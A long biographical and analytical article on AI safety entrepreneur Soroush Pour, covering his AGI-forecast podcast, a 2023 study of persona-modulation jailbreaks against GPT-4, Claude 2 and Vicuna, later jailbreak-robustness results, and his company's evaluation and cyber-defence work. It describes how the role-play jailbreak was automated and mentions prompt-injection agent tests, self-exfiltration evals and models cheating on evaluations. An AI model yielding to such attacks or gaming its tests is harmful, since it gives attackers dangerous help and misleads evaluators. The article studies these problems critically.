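# Soroush Pour: The AGI Show, Harmony Intelligence and the case for an Australian AI safety institute

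## From software entrepreneur to host of The AGI Show

Soroush Pour is an Australian software entrepreneur who works on AI safety. He co-founded and runs Harmony Intelligence, a company that began by testing AI models for catastrophic risks and later moved into cyber defence. He is known mainly for The AGI Show, the podcast he hosted from 2022 to 2024, and for a 2023 study he co-wrote on how easily chatbots' safeguards fail. He also argued at an Australian Senate inquiry in 2024 that the country urgently needed an AI safety institute.

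Pour came to AGI from other fields. He has a degree in mechanical engineering from Duke University in the United States. According to *Soroush J. Pour*, a directory profile on The Org, he began his career in software, with engineering and management jobs at WealthLift, Fireplace Labs and Plaid. He also founded Synbio Automation, which worked on laboratory workflows for biotechnology, and did independent research on alternative proteins. At Vow, a cultured-meat company, he ran special projects and was head of technology. He has sat on the board of Ripe Robotics, which makes fruit-picking robots and whose founder became his main debating partner on the podcast.

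Pour's move into AI began with a six-month sabbatical. Posting as soroushjp on the Effective Altruism Forum, he wrote that he had spent it studying and "tinkering with AI systems", and that he was sharing what he learned through the show. He also took the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA), a training course for engineers entering the field. In *The AGI Show podcast*, his post announcing the show on LessWrong, a forum where AI risk has long been discussed, he wrote that he now worked full-time on alignment. The early episodes are therefore best heard as the work of a host who was still learning the subject.

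Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches human abilities across most intellectual tasks. Definitions vary, and Pour's includes physical work too. An AGI timeline is a forecast of when AGI will arrive, usually a date with a probability. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. An evaluation, or eval, is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Red-teaming means looking for ways a system fails or can be misused, so that someone can fix them. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards are meant to refuse, for example a forbidden request presented as a scene in a novel.

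### The first five episodes

The show opened with an eight-minute introduction on 12 November 2022, according to a directory listing of Pour's *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Show with Soroush Pour* (2022). The first interview followed on 25 November, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Pour aimed the show at people with roughly a technical undergraduate degree and no background in alignment. He planned a series of episodes on when AGI would arrive, then a second series on how to respond.

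The first run of Pour's *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Show with Soroush Pour* had four guests in five episodes, according to its episode list. Logan Riggs Smith, an alignment researcher, was the first guest. Alex Browne, a machine-learning engineer, followed in January 2023, then Jack Kendall, chief technology officer of the chip company Rain.AI. The other guest was Ryan Kupyn, a forecasting researcher at Amazon who had won a 2022 prediction contest run by the newsletter Astral Codex Ten. Browne returned in May 2023 because he had changed his mind.

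When Browne returned to the show four months after first appearing, OpenAI had released GPT-4, and Browne now expected AGI sooner. Pour's notes (2023) to that episode list the evidence the two had. GPT-4 scored in the top 10% on the bar exam for lawyers, where its predecessor had scored in the bottom 10%. It solved 31 of 41 easy programming problems, up from 12, but only 3 of 45 hard ones. The notes also cover PaLM-E, a Google model in which knowledge learned from text helped a robot with physical tasks. Pour calls this transfer surprising in the notes because the two domains seem unrelated. GPT-4 had not persuaded Pour that AGI was close, and the forecast he recorded a month later was a late one.

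### Episode 6: two forecasts

Pour recorded episode 6 on 18 June 2023 with Hunter Jay, who had co-hosted the first interview, and released it on 19 July. Jay, who writes on LessWrong as HunterJay, founded Ripe Robotics and ran it from 2019 to 2024. In *Will we see AGI this decade?*, Pour (2023) presented the episode as a synthesis of the earlier interviews and further data, and linked to a table of both men's predictions.

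They agreed that AGI meant AI able to do most or all of the work people do that has economic or political value. Superintelligence meant a system that significantly exceeds humans at most or all of those tasks. They counted it as an intelligence explosion if the world's total intelligence, human and artificial together, grew at least a hundredfold in under ten years.

| | Pour, 10% chance by | Pour, 50% chance by | Pour, 90% chance by | Jay, 50% chance by |
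|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | 2043 | 2068 | 2068 (probably a slip) | 2029 |
| Superintelligence | 2053 | 2088 | 2180 | 2032 |
| Intelligence explosion | 2063 | 2098 | Never | No date in Jay's later essay |

Pour's 90% date for AGI cannot be right. He entered 2068 for both 50% and 90%, with identical reasoning, yet he expected superintelligence 10 to 30 years after AGI and did not reach 90% on superintelligence until 2180. The second 2068 looks like a copying error, and his real 90% date for AGI is unknown. Pour entered "never" in the bottom row because he thought there was at least a 10% chance that intelligence explosions are impossible, so the probability could not reach 90% in any year.

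Pour reached his central date of 2068 by adding three periods, totalling 45 years, to 2023. His 50% case relies on "bioanchors", a method that the researcher Ajeya Cotra set out in a 2020 report. It uses biological quantities, such as the computation performed by a human brain or by all animals with neurons over the course of evolution, to estimate how much computing an equally capable AI would require. Pour assumed that these estimates are correct and that existing hardware falls short of them, and he allowed about 25 years for good enough hardware to arrive. He added ten years for gathering data and for sequential reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by acting and observing the results, presumably because each step depends on the one before, which limits how much extra machines can speed it up. He allowed another ten years to bring AI up to human level on physical and other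 remaining tasks.

In his 10% case, AGI doesn't have to wait for new hardware, because the bioanchors estimates are too high and existing chips suffice with incremental improvements. Developers can also train mostly on existing and synthetic data (data that AI systems or simulations generate). AI then matches people at cognitive work by 2033, though at a high cost per hour, and at all other work by 2043. Removing the 25-year wait for hardware from his central case also gives 2043. Pour's forecast therefore depends almost entirely on whether the biological estimates are a good guide to how much computing AGI needs.

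Jay thought they were a poor one. A year after the recording, he wrote up his side in *Superintelligent AI is possible in the 2020s* (Jay, 2024), with corrections from Pour before publication. Estimates of the brain's computation run from 10^12 to 10^28 operations per second, a range he calls "hilariously wide", and supercomputers already fall inside it at about 10^18. His own, narrower estimate multiplies 10^10 neurons by 10^3 synapses each and 10^2 signals a second to get 10^15, then by another 1,000 to cover whatever else neurons do, which brings it to 10^18. He compares the anchor based on evolution to counting the generations of flying animals to work out how many prototypes an aircraft needs, even though people overtook birds without repeating their history.

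The reply is better on evolution than on the brain. A supercomputer may be able to run a mind, but that does not settle how much computing it takes to train one, and Pour's calculation, with hardware first and learning afterwards, reads most naturally as a claim about training. Jay's stronger point may be about Cotra. Pour relied on her method, but by 2024 she had already moved her median date to 2036, much earlier than her 2020 report had projected.

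To support his case, Jay argued that AI models kept reaching top scores on one benchmark after another, and that progress had several sources, so if one failed, another could replace it. If text ran short, developers could train on video and audio, which he estimated would provide another 1,700 trillion tokens (the word fragments, or their equivalent, that models learn from). They could also generate data in subjects like mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Better algorithms, he said, were halving the computing needed for a given result every eight or nine months. He granted that language models made poor agents, with no lasting memory and little training in carrying out long plans, but he expected engineers to fix this as they had fixed earlier faults. He also expected AI systems to do a good share of that engineering soon.

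To show that progress was beating expectations, Jay cited forecasts that Jacob Steinhardt's research group had commissioned in 2021. The forecasters expected AI to score 32% on MATH, a test of competition mathematics, by June 2024, but the best system scored 88%. Progress on recognising actions in video was slower than forecast. A reader commented on the essay that developers had probably spent far more money than anyone foresaw in 2021, so progress per dollar might have been below expectations. Jay replied that he had no good information either way. The objection is fair because a trend that depends on growing budgets can stop when budgets stop growing.

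He also made testable predictions. He gave a chance of about 70% that by the end of 2025 a frontier model would score 85% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles meant to test reasoning on unfamiliar problems, and a chance of more than 80% that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2026. Both happened early, with OpenAI's o3 passing 85% on the puzzles in December 2024 and models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reaching gold-medal scores in July 2025. In Pour's central scenario, AI would not match people at cognitive work until about 2058, a date that is hard to defend after results like these.

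They are less help with the last ten years of Pour's sum, which cover physical work. Even Jay, who built robots for a living, put the chance of a humanoid robot doing most everyday chores as well as a person at less than 20% by 2026, and above 80% only by 2034. His AGI forecast was also wide, and did not reach 90% until 2060. The two men's central dates are 39 years apart, but Jay saw a real chance that AGI would take decades, and Pour gave it a one in ten chance of arriving within twenty years.

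More recent forecasts show the same split. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra said AI that could sustain itself without people was "more likely than not within 10 years". In the same conversation, the journalist Timothy B. Lee gave it less than a 10% chance within 20 years and a median of 50 years, because self-driving cars and delivery robots had always taken longer than expected. Lee's median is close to the 45 years Pour gave in 2023, and his reason would fit Pour's last ten years well. However, this milestone is more demanding than AGI as Pour defined it, so Cotra's forecast looks even further from Pour's.

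Pour's forecast for the step after AGI also looks slow. On his quickest path, AI matches people at cognitive work in 2033 and reaches superintelligence 20 years later, in 2053. In *My AI Opinions*, a June 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander estimated the gap between AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI plainly smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. He gave a 50% chance that it would be less than four years and a 75% chance that it would be less than ten.

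Pour listed a much more sceptical report in the episode's further reading, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023). Pour, using his own definition of AGI, put the chance at 10% by 2043. That may be enough to explain his change of career, since someone who thinks AGI could be disastrous does not have to think it imminent to start work on it. The 2023 table may not reflect his current view. The most recent information on his dates is from August 2024, when Jay wrote that the two had not really resolved their disagreement.

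### Episodes 7 to 14: what to do about it

The second run began on 2 August 2023 with Richard Dazeley, an alignment researcher at Deakin University in Melbourne, discussing technical and government responses to AGI. Old forecasts came up early in the conversation, and Dazeley later sent a correction to the dates, which Pour published with some examples of his own. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, another founder, predicted a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. These failed predictions are the best argument in the show's notes for Pour's caution, and they are a reason to doubt any confident date, including his own.

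After Dazeley, the show's discussion of how to respond was largely about how to join in. Jamie Bernardi of BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, talked about getting started. Adam Gleave described FAR AI, a non-profit that takes on research too expensive for universities and not ready for the market. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, a mentoring programme for new alignment researchers, explained who should apply. Thomas Larsen of the Center for AI Policy in Washington gave a brief overview of technical alignment research, updating a survey that had taken him about 75 hours in 2022. In March 2024 Rob Miles, who makes the most popular video series on alignment, talked about education and advocacy. The show gave little separate time to government policy, which later took Pour to the Senate.

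The last two episodes came out together on 19 June 2024. One, nearly three hours long, was with Stephen Casper, a doctoral student at MIT who studies the inner workings of AI models and their resistance to attack. The other returned to timelines with Katja Grace, who leads research at AI Impacts. Her group had surveyed AI researchers on when machines would be able to do everything people do. Pour called the survey "rigorous" in his episode notes (*Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Show with Soroush Pour*) and wrote that researchers had "dramatically reduced their timelines". According to Jay, the median date moved from 2061 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 one. Pour's own estimate of 2068 had been a few years later than the typical researcher's answer when he gave it. It was now two decades later than the median, and his notes for the Grace episode don't give a new date.

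A survey like Grace's, which sends the same question to thousands of researchers, can show how opinion is spread and whether it is moving, though the results depend on who replies. Pour's interviews with four guests could not show this, especially since one guest was his friend and appeared twice, and another sold chips for neural networks. The guests were people who accepted Pour's invitations, and nearly everyone he invited already thought AGI worth planning for. The best-known doubters did not appear, among them Yann LeCun, then at Meta, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose essay on the limits of scaling Jay took as his starting point.

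The interviews show the assumptions behind a forecast better than a survey median does. In episode 6, a listener can see that 25 of Pour's 45 years rest on one assumption about hardware, and can recalculate without it. The choice of guests did not simply produce agreement, since after five episodes on the arrival of AGI, Pour's median date was 45 years away.

Some guests were, or later became, Pour's colleagues. Browne had worked with Pour at several companies before either interview, and later co-founded Harmony Intelligence with him. Casper had written the 2023 jailbreak study with Pour before appearing on the show.

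## What the 2023 jailbreak study measured

Pour's best-known research came out in November 2023, while the podcast was still running. *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation* (Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that got chatbots to answer forbidden requests by leading them to play characters who would comply. Another model automated most of the work. "Black-box" means the attacker can only send text to a model and read its replies, as any customer can. "Transferable" means prompts developed on one model also worked on others.

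Four of the six authors, including Pour, share equal credit. The team thanked ARENA, the course Pour had taken, for supporting the project at the start and bringing many of them together. In a forum post of the same name, Pour, rusheb and colleagues (2023) said they wanted to show that leading models "can't be fully aligned to the desires of their creators", and that the usual training methods do not make models robust. The results support only the narrower claim that three models of 2023 had a serious weakness. They don't settle whether better training or extra filters could remove it.

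### How the test worked

The team listed 43 categories of content that AI companies' usage policies prohibited, from academic cheating and tax evasion to terrorism. For each category, GPT-4 wrote one test question and 15 jailbreak prompts. Each target model answered each prompt three times, giving 45 answers per category and 1,935 per model. As a baseline, each model also answered every question 20 times without a jailbreak, giving 860 answers.

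The team tested the attack on GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2 and Vicuna-33B, a smaller model that anyone can download. They developed it on GPT-4 and then tried the same prompts on the other two. GPT-4 also classified each answer as harmful or harmless. The harmful completion rate is the share of answers it classified as harmful.

| Target model | Harmful completion rate, baseline | Harmful completion rate, with jailbreak | Baseline answers labelled harmful, out of 860 |
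|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.23% | 42.48% | 2 |
| Claude 2 | 1.40% | 61.03% | 12 |
| Vicuna-33B | 0.23% | 35.92% | 2 |

The rates come from the paper. It does not give the counts in the last column, but they follow from the rates. One sentence in the results section swaps the jailbreak figures for Claude 2 and Vicuna. The tables and abstract agree with each other, and the authors later call Claude 2 the most vulnerable of the three models.

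A model's rate also depends heavily on the attack used. Shah and colleagues point out that an earlier jailbreak by Andy Zou and others succeeded 46.9% of the time against GPT-4 but only 2.1% against Claude 2. Judged by that result alone, Claude 2 would have seemed well defended.

Harmful completion rates also varied widely between categories. Across the three models, the rate was 96% for promoting xenophobia and 81% for promoting sexism, but 10% for spreading malware and 3% for encouraging theft. GPT-4 scored 100% for promoting cults and 9% for supporting terrorism. The overall rate weights every category equally, so a bigoted opinion counts as much as help with a crime. None of the 43 categories covers biological or chemical weapons, so the rates are a poor measure of catastrophic risk.

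Each model gave 1,935 answers to only 43 questions, one per category, so a badly chosen question spoils all 45 answers in its category. The authors admit that some questions did not test what they were meant to test. For "advocating for genocide", GPT-4 wrote a question about population control because its safeguards stopped it from writing anything more explicit.

Mild questions may also help explain the very low baseline of 0.23%. An innocent question gives a model little to refuse and little reason to answer harmfully, so the low baseline is weak evidence that the safeguards were working. For such questions, the rise to 42.48% shows how much playing a character changed GPT-4's answers, but not how often the model complied with requests it would otherwise have refused.

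### The "185 times" figure

The paper's headline finding is that GPT-4 gave harmful answers 185 times as often with the jailbreak as without it. This is the ratio of the two rates, 42.48% and 0.23%. The lower rate amounts to only two of 860 answers, a small count that the paper does not discuss. The table below, which is not in the paper, shows how the ratio would change if the classifier had labelled one or four baseline answers harmful instead of two.

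| Baseline answers labelled harmful | Baseline rate | Times as common with the jailbreak | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12% | 365 | 42.4 |
| 2 (the actual count) | 0.23% | 183 | 42.2 |
| 4 | 0.47% | 91 | 42.0 |

The headline figure is 185 because the authors divided by a rounded rate. The actual count gives 183. One fewer baseline answer would have doubled the figure, and two more would have halved it. The rise in percentage points would hardly have changed, so it is the better way to report the result.

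Ratios also rank the models in the wrong order. Claude 2 gave the most harmful answers under attack, but by the same calculation its harmful answers became only 44 times as common, compared with about 154 times for Vicuna. Claude 2's ratio is lower only because it gave 12 harmful answers in the baseline.

### What the classifier missed

To check the classifier, the authors labelled 300 randomly chosen answers by hand and judged 120 of them harmful. The classifier's recall, the share of harmful answers that it caught, was 0.66. Its precision, the share of its "harmful" labels that were correct, was 0.91. The paper gives these as ratios, and they convert into approximate counts as follows:

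- Caught: 120 × 0.66 = 79 harmful answers.
- Missed: 120 − 79 = 41 harmful answers.
- False alarms: 79 ÷ 0.91 = 87 answers labelled harmful, of which 8 were harmless.

The classifier therefore found about 87 harmful answers where the authors had found 120, which is why they call their rates a lower bound. If it made errors in the same proportions throughout, GPT-4's true rate under attack would be about 59%. This estimate is rough because the 300 answers included baseline ones and precision varies with how common harmful answers are. The lower bound is also less reliable for single categories. For Vicuna on body shaming, for example, the classifier flagged only one of 45 answers, and that one could be a false positive.

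The rates are a lower bound on how often the models wrote text that the authors considered harmful. The authors acknowledge that this is not the same as real harm. Their classifier did not measure whether an answer gave information that was hard to find with a search engine, or whether a model could carry out the harmful act itself.

Later work suggests that models can be considerably more useful than a web search alone. In December 2025, the British government's AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that non-experts using leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In spring 2026, covert testers from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) got feasible attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*,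 the information was not new, but the chatbots turned it into plans within hours, where the work might otherwise have taken weeks or months. An answer can therefore be dangerous even if every fact in it is already public. Neither finding is very relevant to the bigoted opinions that raised the 2023 averages.

The most alarming examples in the paper's abstract, instructions for making methamphetamine and a bomb, came from a separate experiment in which a person adjusted the automated output at each stage and continued the conversation. The authors estimate that this took 10 to 30 minutes per attack, compared with one to four hours entirely by hand. They report that it worked for almost all the test questions, but they give only selected examples and no success rate. The 42.48% in the abstract comes from the fully automated version, in which the classifier judged only the first reply.

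More recent measures are meant to fill some of these gaps. Ferreira reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (2026) that in November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed grading jailbreaks by how much capability they give an attacker, how widely they work and how easy they are to use. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that also scores models on answering harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would otherwise rank first. Such a model would also have had a perfect score of 0% in the 2023 study.

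### Publishing an attack

Pour and his co-authors argued that cheap automated attacks help defenders. Producing 45 jailbroken answers in one category cost less than $3 and took under ten minutes, so a developer could search for weaknesses across many topics without paying people to find each one. They also argued that it is better to discover a flaw through research than through a failure in public use. Pour told Scientific American that the team wanted to "show that it was possible".

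Attackers would pay the same $3. The authors recognised this risk, so they told the organisations responsible for the models before publishing, and they described the method in general terms, without the prompts or the details of how they had written them.

Telling developers first is the easier precaution to defend because it gives them time to fix the problem. This worked recently with GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026. Before the release, the biosecurity group SecureBio tested an early variant with its outer filters switched off. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), that variant rarely refused requests for help in evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied another that refused all such requests. The versions with full safeguards had refused these requests throughout.

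Withholding the prompts makes the attack harder to copy, but it also prevents outsiders from rerunning the test to check the 42.48% figure. Two of Pour's co-authors later criticised measurement in this kind of research. Casper co-wrote Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, and the criticism in its title would also fairly apply to the 2023 study. Javier Rando was the lead author of Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, which argues that the field's problems have worsened since it turned to large language models.

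Rando went further in *Do not write that jailbreak paper*. He compared the stream of new jailbreaks to ImageNet, the image-recognition contest in which research groups competed for the top score, and complained that the new work added little to the understanding of security. He advised researchers to avoid working on new jailbreaks unless they had a very good reason. The 2023 study was easier to justify than most, because it showed how cheaply one model could find weaknesses in another. Later testers have taken that kind of automation much further.

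### How safeguards have held up since

The best-defended models have become much harder to jailbreak, at least for the most dangerous requests. UK AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert took ten minutes to find a jailbreak that worked across a range of biological misuse requests on the first system, and more than seven hours on the second. But the institute found such "universal" jailbreaks in every system it tested, and protection was usually weaker outside biology. More capable models were not reliably safer. In data from a public attack contest, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness.

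In July 2026 FAR.AI, the non-profit that Adam Gleave had described on Pour's show, compared how much it cost to jailbreak different developers' models. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), its researchers built a toolkit that automatically combined known jailbreak techniques, and ran several hundred thousand prompts. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemistry or cybersecurity. Finding a universal jailbreak cost less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and breaking Grok 4.5 in every field they tested cost $58. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that an attacker using the toolkit would have to spend more than $14,000 to find one. FAR.AI warns that these two models withstood only the attacks in its test, and that a skilled attacker would do better than the toolkit.

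A different attack had already worked against Claude Fable 5. In June 2026, the US government restricted the model days after its release because of a cybersecurity jailbreak, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. Users regained access on 1 July, after the problem had been dealt with.

Common jailbreak techniques still work on widely used chatbots. In the covert tests, all four chatbots' safeguards reacted, in some cases by suspending accounts, but GAO got past them in under 12 hours each time. The 2023 study was based on role-play, and GAO notes in a separate overview that developers have blocked the best-known role-play attack but that others can still succeed, particularly in combination with other methods.

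In the newest figures, the success rate per jailbreak attempt is low. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that organises public red-teaming contests, puts the chance that a single attempt gets help with biological weapons at 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. For chemical weapons, the chances are 1.4% and 5.7%. In Gray Swan's November 2026 contest, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts against a range of models, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. These rates are not comparable with the 42.48% from 2023 because the requests and attacks were different.

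If each attempt had a 2.9% chance of success, an attacker who made fifty independent attempts would have about a 77% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, however, and a developer may suspend the account long before the fiftieth.

Results can also change after a model's release. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes repeated tests of models from ten developers on the same biology questions. Most scores stayed flat between early October and early November 2026, but the share of harmless questions that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%.

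## Harmony Intelligence: from testing AI models to cyber defence

Pour and Alex Browne started Harmony Intelligence in the second half of 2023. Pour's career profile lists him as chief executive from July 2023, when his sabbatical ended, and he gave the company as his affiliation on the jailbreak study that Shah and colleagues released that November. Browne became chief technology officer in December, according to The Org's *Alex Browne*. Airtree, the company's main investor, gives the founding year as 2023 on its job-board page *Harmony Intelligence*, while Built In's *Harmony Intelligence* gives 2024. The earlier year is more likely, because Pour called the company a year old in October 2024.

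Harmony set out to measure society-wide risks. Australians for AI Safety's *AI Experts Call for National Safety Institute*, a 2024 press release about the Senate hearing where Pour gave evidence, lists four: election manipulation, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and loss of control, meaning AI that people can no longer stop or correct. Nobody can test for a catastrophe directly, so the company looked for abilities that a model would need to cause one. An early job advertisement, *Harmony Intelligence is Hiring!*, lists cybersecurity, biosecurity, persuasion and manipulation, and "self-exfiltration and self-replication", meaning that a model copies itself out of its developer's computers and starts further copies elsewhere. Finding such an ability is good evidence of danger, but failing to find it is weaker evidence of safety because the testers may not have tried hard enough.

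In *Third-Party Evals*, a talk to other AI safety researchers, Pour (2024) called Harmony a "public benefit company" and said its mission was "on equal footing with shareholder returns". This is a little stronger than what the law usually requires. In Delaware, where many American start-ups register, directors of a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. The law doesn't fix how much weight each should get, so directors have room to put safety ahead of profit. Public benefit status does not tie a company to one line of work.

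### The company after one year

Pour gave the talk at a FAR.AI event on 24 October 2024. Harmony then had four research engineers and worked "exclusively" on evaluations, red-teaming and audits for catastrophic risk. Pour said it had worked for two leading AI laboratories, a major government and a research funder, but he named none of them. A typical project measured one risk in one frontier model. Most projects concerned hacking or autonomy (a model's ability to carry out long tasks without supervision), so the company was already focusing on part of its original list.

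He also mentioned two papers, the 2023 jailbreak study and one describing the AI Risk Repository, a public database that Harmony helped MIT's FutureTech group build. People who write about AI risk often use one word for different problems. "Privacy" may refer to a model leaking personal details from its training data, or to a government watching its citizens. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) gathered existing lists of risks and sorted the risks under common headings. Their searches returned 17,288 records. They screened 7,945, using machine-learning software to judge when further screening was unlikely to find anything relevant, then read 91 in full and kept 43. Experts' suggestions had added another 31 by December 2025. The version that the journal *Patterns* published in 2026 contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents.

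The team classified risks by cause, meaning whether a person or an AI system brings about the harm, whether the harm is intended, and whether it happens before or after release. They also sorted risks into seven domains by kind of harm. Harmony's list was narrow by the repository's standards, because election manipulation, cyberattacks and bioterrorism all fall within one domain, malicious use. Slattery and colleagues also found that only 7% of the documents covered risks from several AI systems interacting, and only 3% covered the welfare of AI systems. These percentages measure how many documents cover a risk, which may have little to do with how likely or serious it is, so a tester can use the repository to check for omissions but not to decide what to measure first.

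Harmony's clients are unnamed, but the Australian government has acknowledged its help with two international testing exercises. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes tests of whether models that seem safe in English are also safe in other languages. The department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes tests of agents, AI systems that plan and use tools to carry out tasks. Both times, the department credits researchers at the same five organisations, including Harmony, but doesn't say who did what. The full report on the agent tests lists many contributors, but not Pour or Browne.

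### Pour's lessons on testing

Most of Pour's talk was about what makes an evaluation useful. He put good design first, especially choosing to test something that matters. He said that in many evaluations, a model triggers the warning and people reply that the result shows nothing important. Harmony looked for results that would change people's minds, such as evidence of a large shift in the balance between hackers and defenders. The jailbreak study does poorly by this standard because it did not test whether the chatbots' answers would help anyone do harm.

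A test must also measure what it is meant to measure, a property researchers call construct validity. Pour's example was a trial with a human baseline. Suppose a model answers 80% of a set of hacking questions correctly. If novices with a search engine also score 80%, the model adds little to what people can already do. If they score 20%, it may let many more people do skilled work. Testers therefore need the human baseline to interpret the model's score. UK AISI's study of virus protocols included one.

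The agent tests that Harmony assisted show how hard it is to make a test valid. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which two models worked as agents in nine languages, and two other models and human annotators judged their behaviour. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless, but a file that the agent had to read contained hidden instructions to send private data or money to a stranger. A third set was ambiguous or unsafe in ways the user had not noticed, such as a request to post a batch of tweets, one of which contained a password.

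In the ambiguous tasks, an agent passed if it finished the job safely or asked for clarification. It failed if it did something potentially harmful, refused, or could not operate the tools. A low pass rate could therefore mean that an agent was dangerous, overcautious or bad at using the tools. This scoring makes sense if the aim is to find agents that people can rely on, but it would fail Pour's test as a measure of danger alone. The participating institutes said they wanted to improve methods and that the models' scores were not their main interest.

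Pour also learned that much of evaluation is ordinary software engineering. Testers have to start many virtual machines, which are simulated computers, and wipe them after each run. Otherwise an agent might find files left by an earlier attempt and use them to solve the task. Seah and colleagues had a related problem because some of the benchmarks they borrowed from used a language model to imitate the agent's tools, and an imitated tool can respond differently each time. They wrote fixed tools by hand so that agents in every language would face the same conditions. None of the tools acted on the outside world, which avoided accidents but made the tests less realistic.

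The remaining lessons were about how a small company gets things done. Pour thought too many people wrote about the importance of evaluations instead of building them and talking to the people who would use them. He also advised testers to learn what laboratories and governments could realistically accept, and to run a limited test when the "gold plated version" was impossible.

That advice is practical, but it carries a risk that Pour did not discuss in the talk. A company that tests a laboratory's models usually needs its permission, and often its money. If the company adapts its tests to what clients will accept, it may gradually stop asking the questions they least want to answer.

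Pour ended by asking governments to make evaluations and audits mandatory "on some level", because laboratories had too little incentive to prioritise them. He also asked for more research on evaluation itself, since testers had no principled way to choose which risks to measure and little idea how completely their tests covered them.

### Does testing change anything?

By calling for mandatory tests, Pour in effect concedes much of the usual objection to companies like Harmony, which is that a test result does not make a model safer. If no rule requires a developer to act on the result, the developer can release the model anyway, and may even cite the testing as proof of responsibility. UK AISI, which has far more access and staff than Harmony had, says that its tests are not "government safety certificates" and that it never endorses a model's safety. It says the tests give governments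 an empirical basis for deciding whether and how to intervene. That is useful only if someone has the power to intervene and uses it. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, adds that the institutions meant to use evaluations can be dismantled or end up duplicating one another's work.

Some test results have led to action without a law on testing. OpenAI replaced an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra after SecureBio reported its weaknesses, and the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 over a jailbreak. But OpenAI was free to ignore SecureBio, and a government that acts case by case may not act next time.

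Defenders of third-party testing reply that evaluators helped bring rules about by working out how to run the tests, since a legislature can hardly require a test that nobody knows how to run. When Pour spoke, the European Union had already passed its AI Act. Since August 2025, Article 55 of the Act has required developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. This gives Pour part of what he asked for, but developers may do the testing themselves, so it does not guarantee work for outside evaluators.

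Researchers also explain the risks to lawmakers in person, as Pour did in Canberra. According to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, Sanders chose researchers rather than company executives to brief US senators in September 2026. That same week, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules.

It is hard to say how much credit evaluators deserve. Actual attacks have probably influenced American politicians at least as much as test results have. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that Senator Josh Hawley wrote to OpenAI about a planned investigation of its role in a July 2026 cyberattack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. IAPP still thought a federal AI safety law was unlikely before the November election. Neither of Harmony's two papers reports its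 work for clients, so outsiders cannot tell whether that work ever led a laboratory to change a model.

Governments now do some of the work that Harmony was founded to do. In July 2026, UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published a joint assessment of the hacking skills of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models. That month UK AISI also reported that frontier models had cheated in its evaluations. Cheating bears directly on Pour's point about validity, because a model that gets around a task can earn a score that doesn't measure the skill being tested.

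### The turn to cyber defence

On 11 March 2025, five months after the talk, Harmony Intelligence announced that it had raised US$3 million in seed funding to build AI for cyber defence. Airtree, an Australian venture capital firm, led the round, and more than 30 others joined, including Eric Ries, who wrote *The Lean Startup*. Executives from Canva, Adept AI and Pour's former employer, Plaid, also invested, according to Startup Daily's *US-Australian cybersecurity startup hacks $4.75 million Seed round*. Stockhead's *Australian AI hacking helper attracts big investors* put the company's value at more than A$10 million.

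The planned product was an automated penetration tester. In penetration testing, a company lets friendly hackers attack its systems so that it can repair the weaknesses they find. People usually do this by hand and at intervals. Pour told Stockhead that Harmony's software would run continuously and find a hole within minutes of a customer's engineers accidentally opening one. A few early customers were helping to design the software, which Harmony hoped to release within six months.

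Pour argued for the product on the grounds that he expected AI systems to become as good as the world's best hackers and to do in minutes what takes a person hours, days or weeks. In the announcement, he described attacks that "can overwhelm traditional institutions and defenses". Browne said attackers would exploit flaws faster than human teams could patch them, and concluded that only AI defences could keep ahead.

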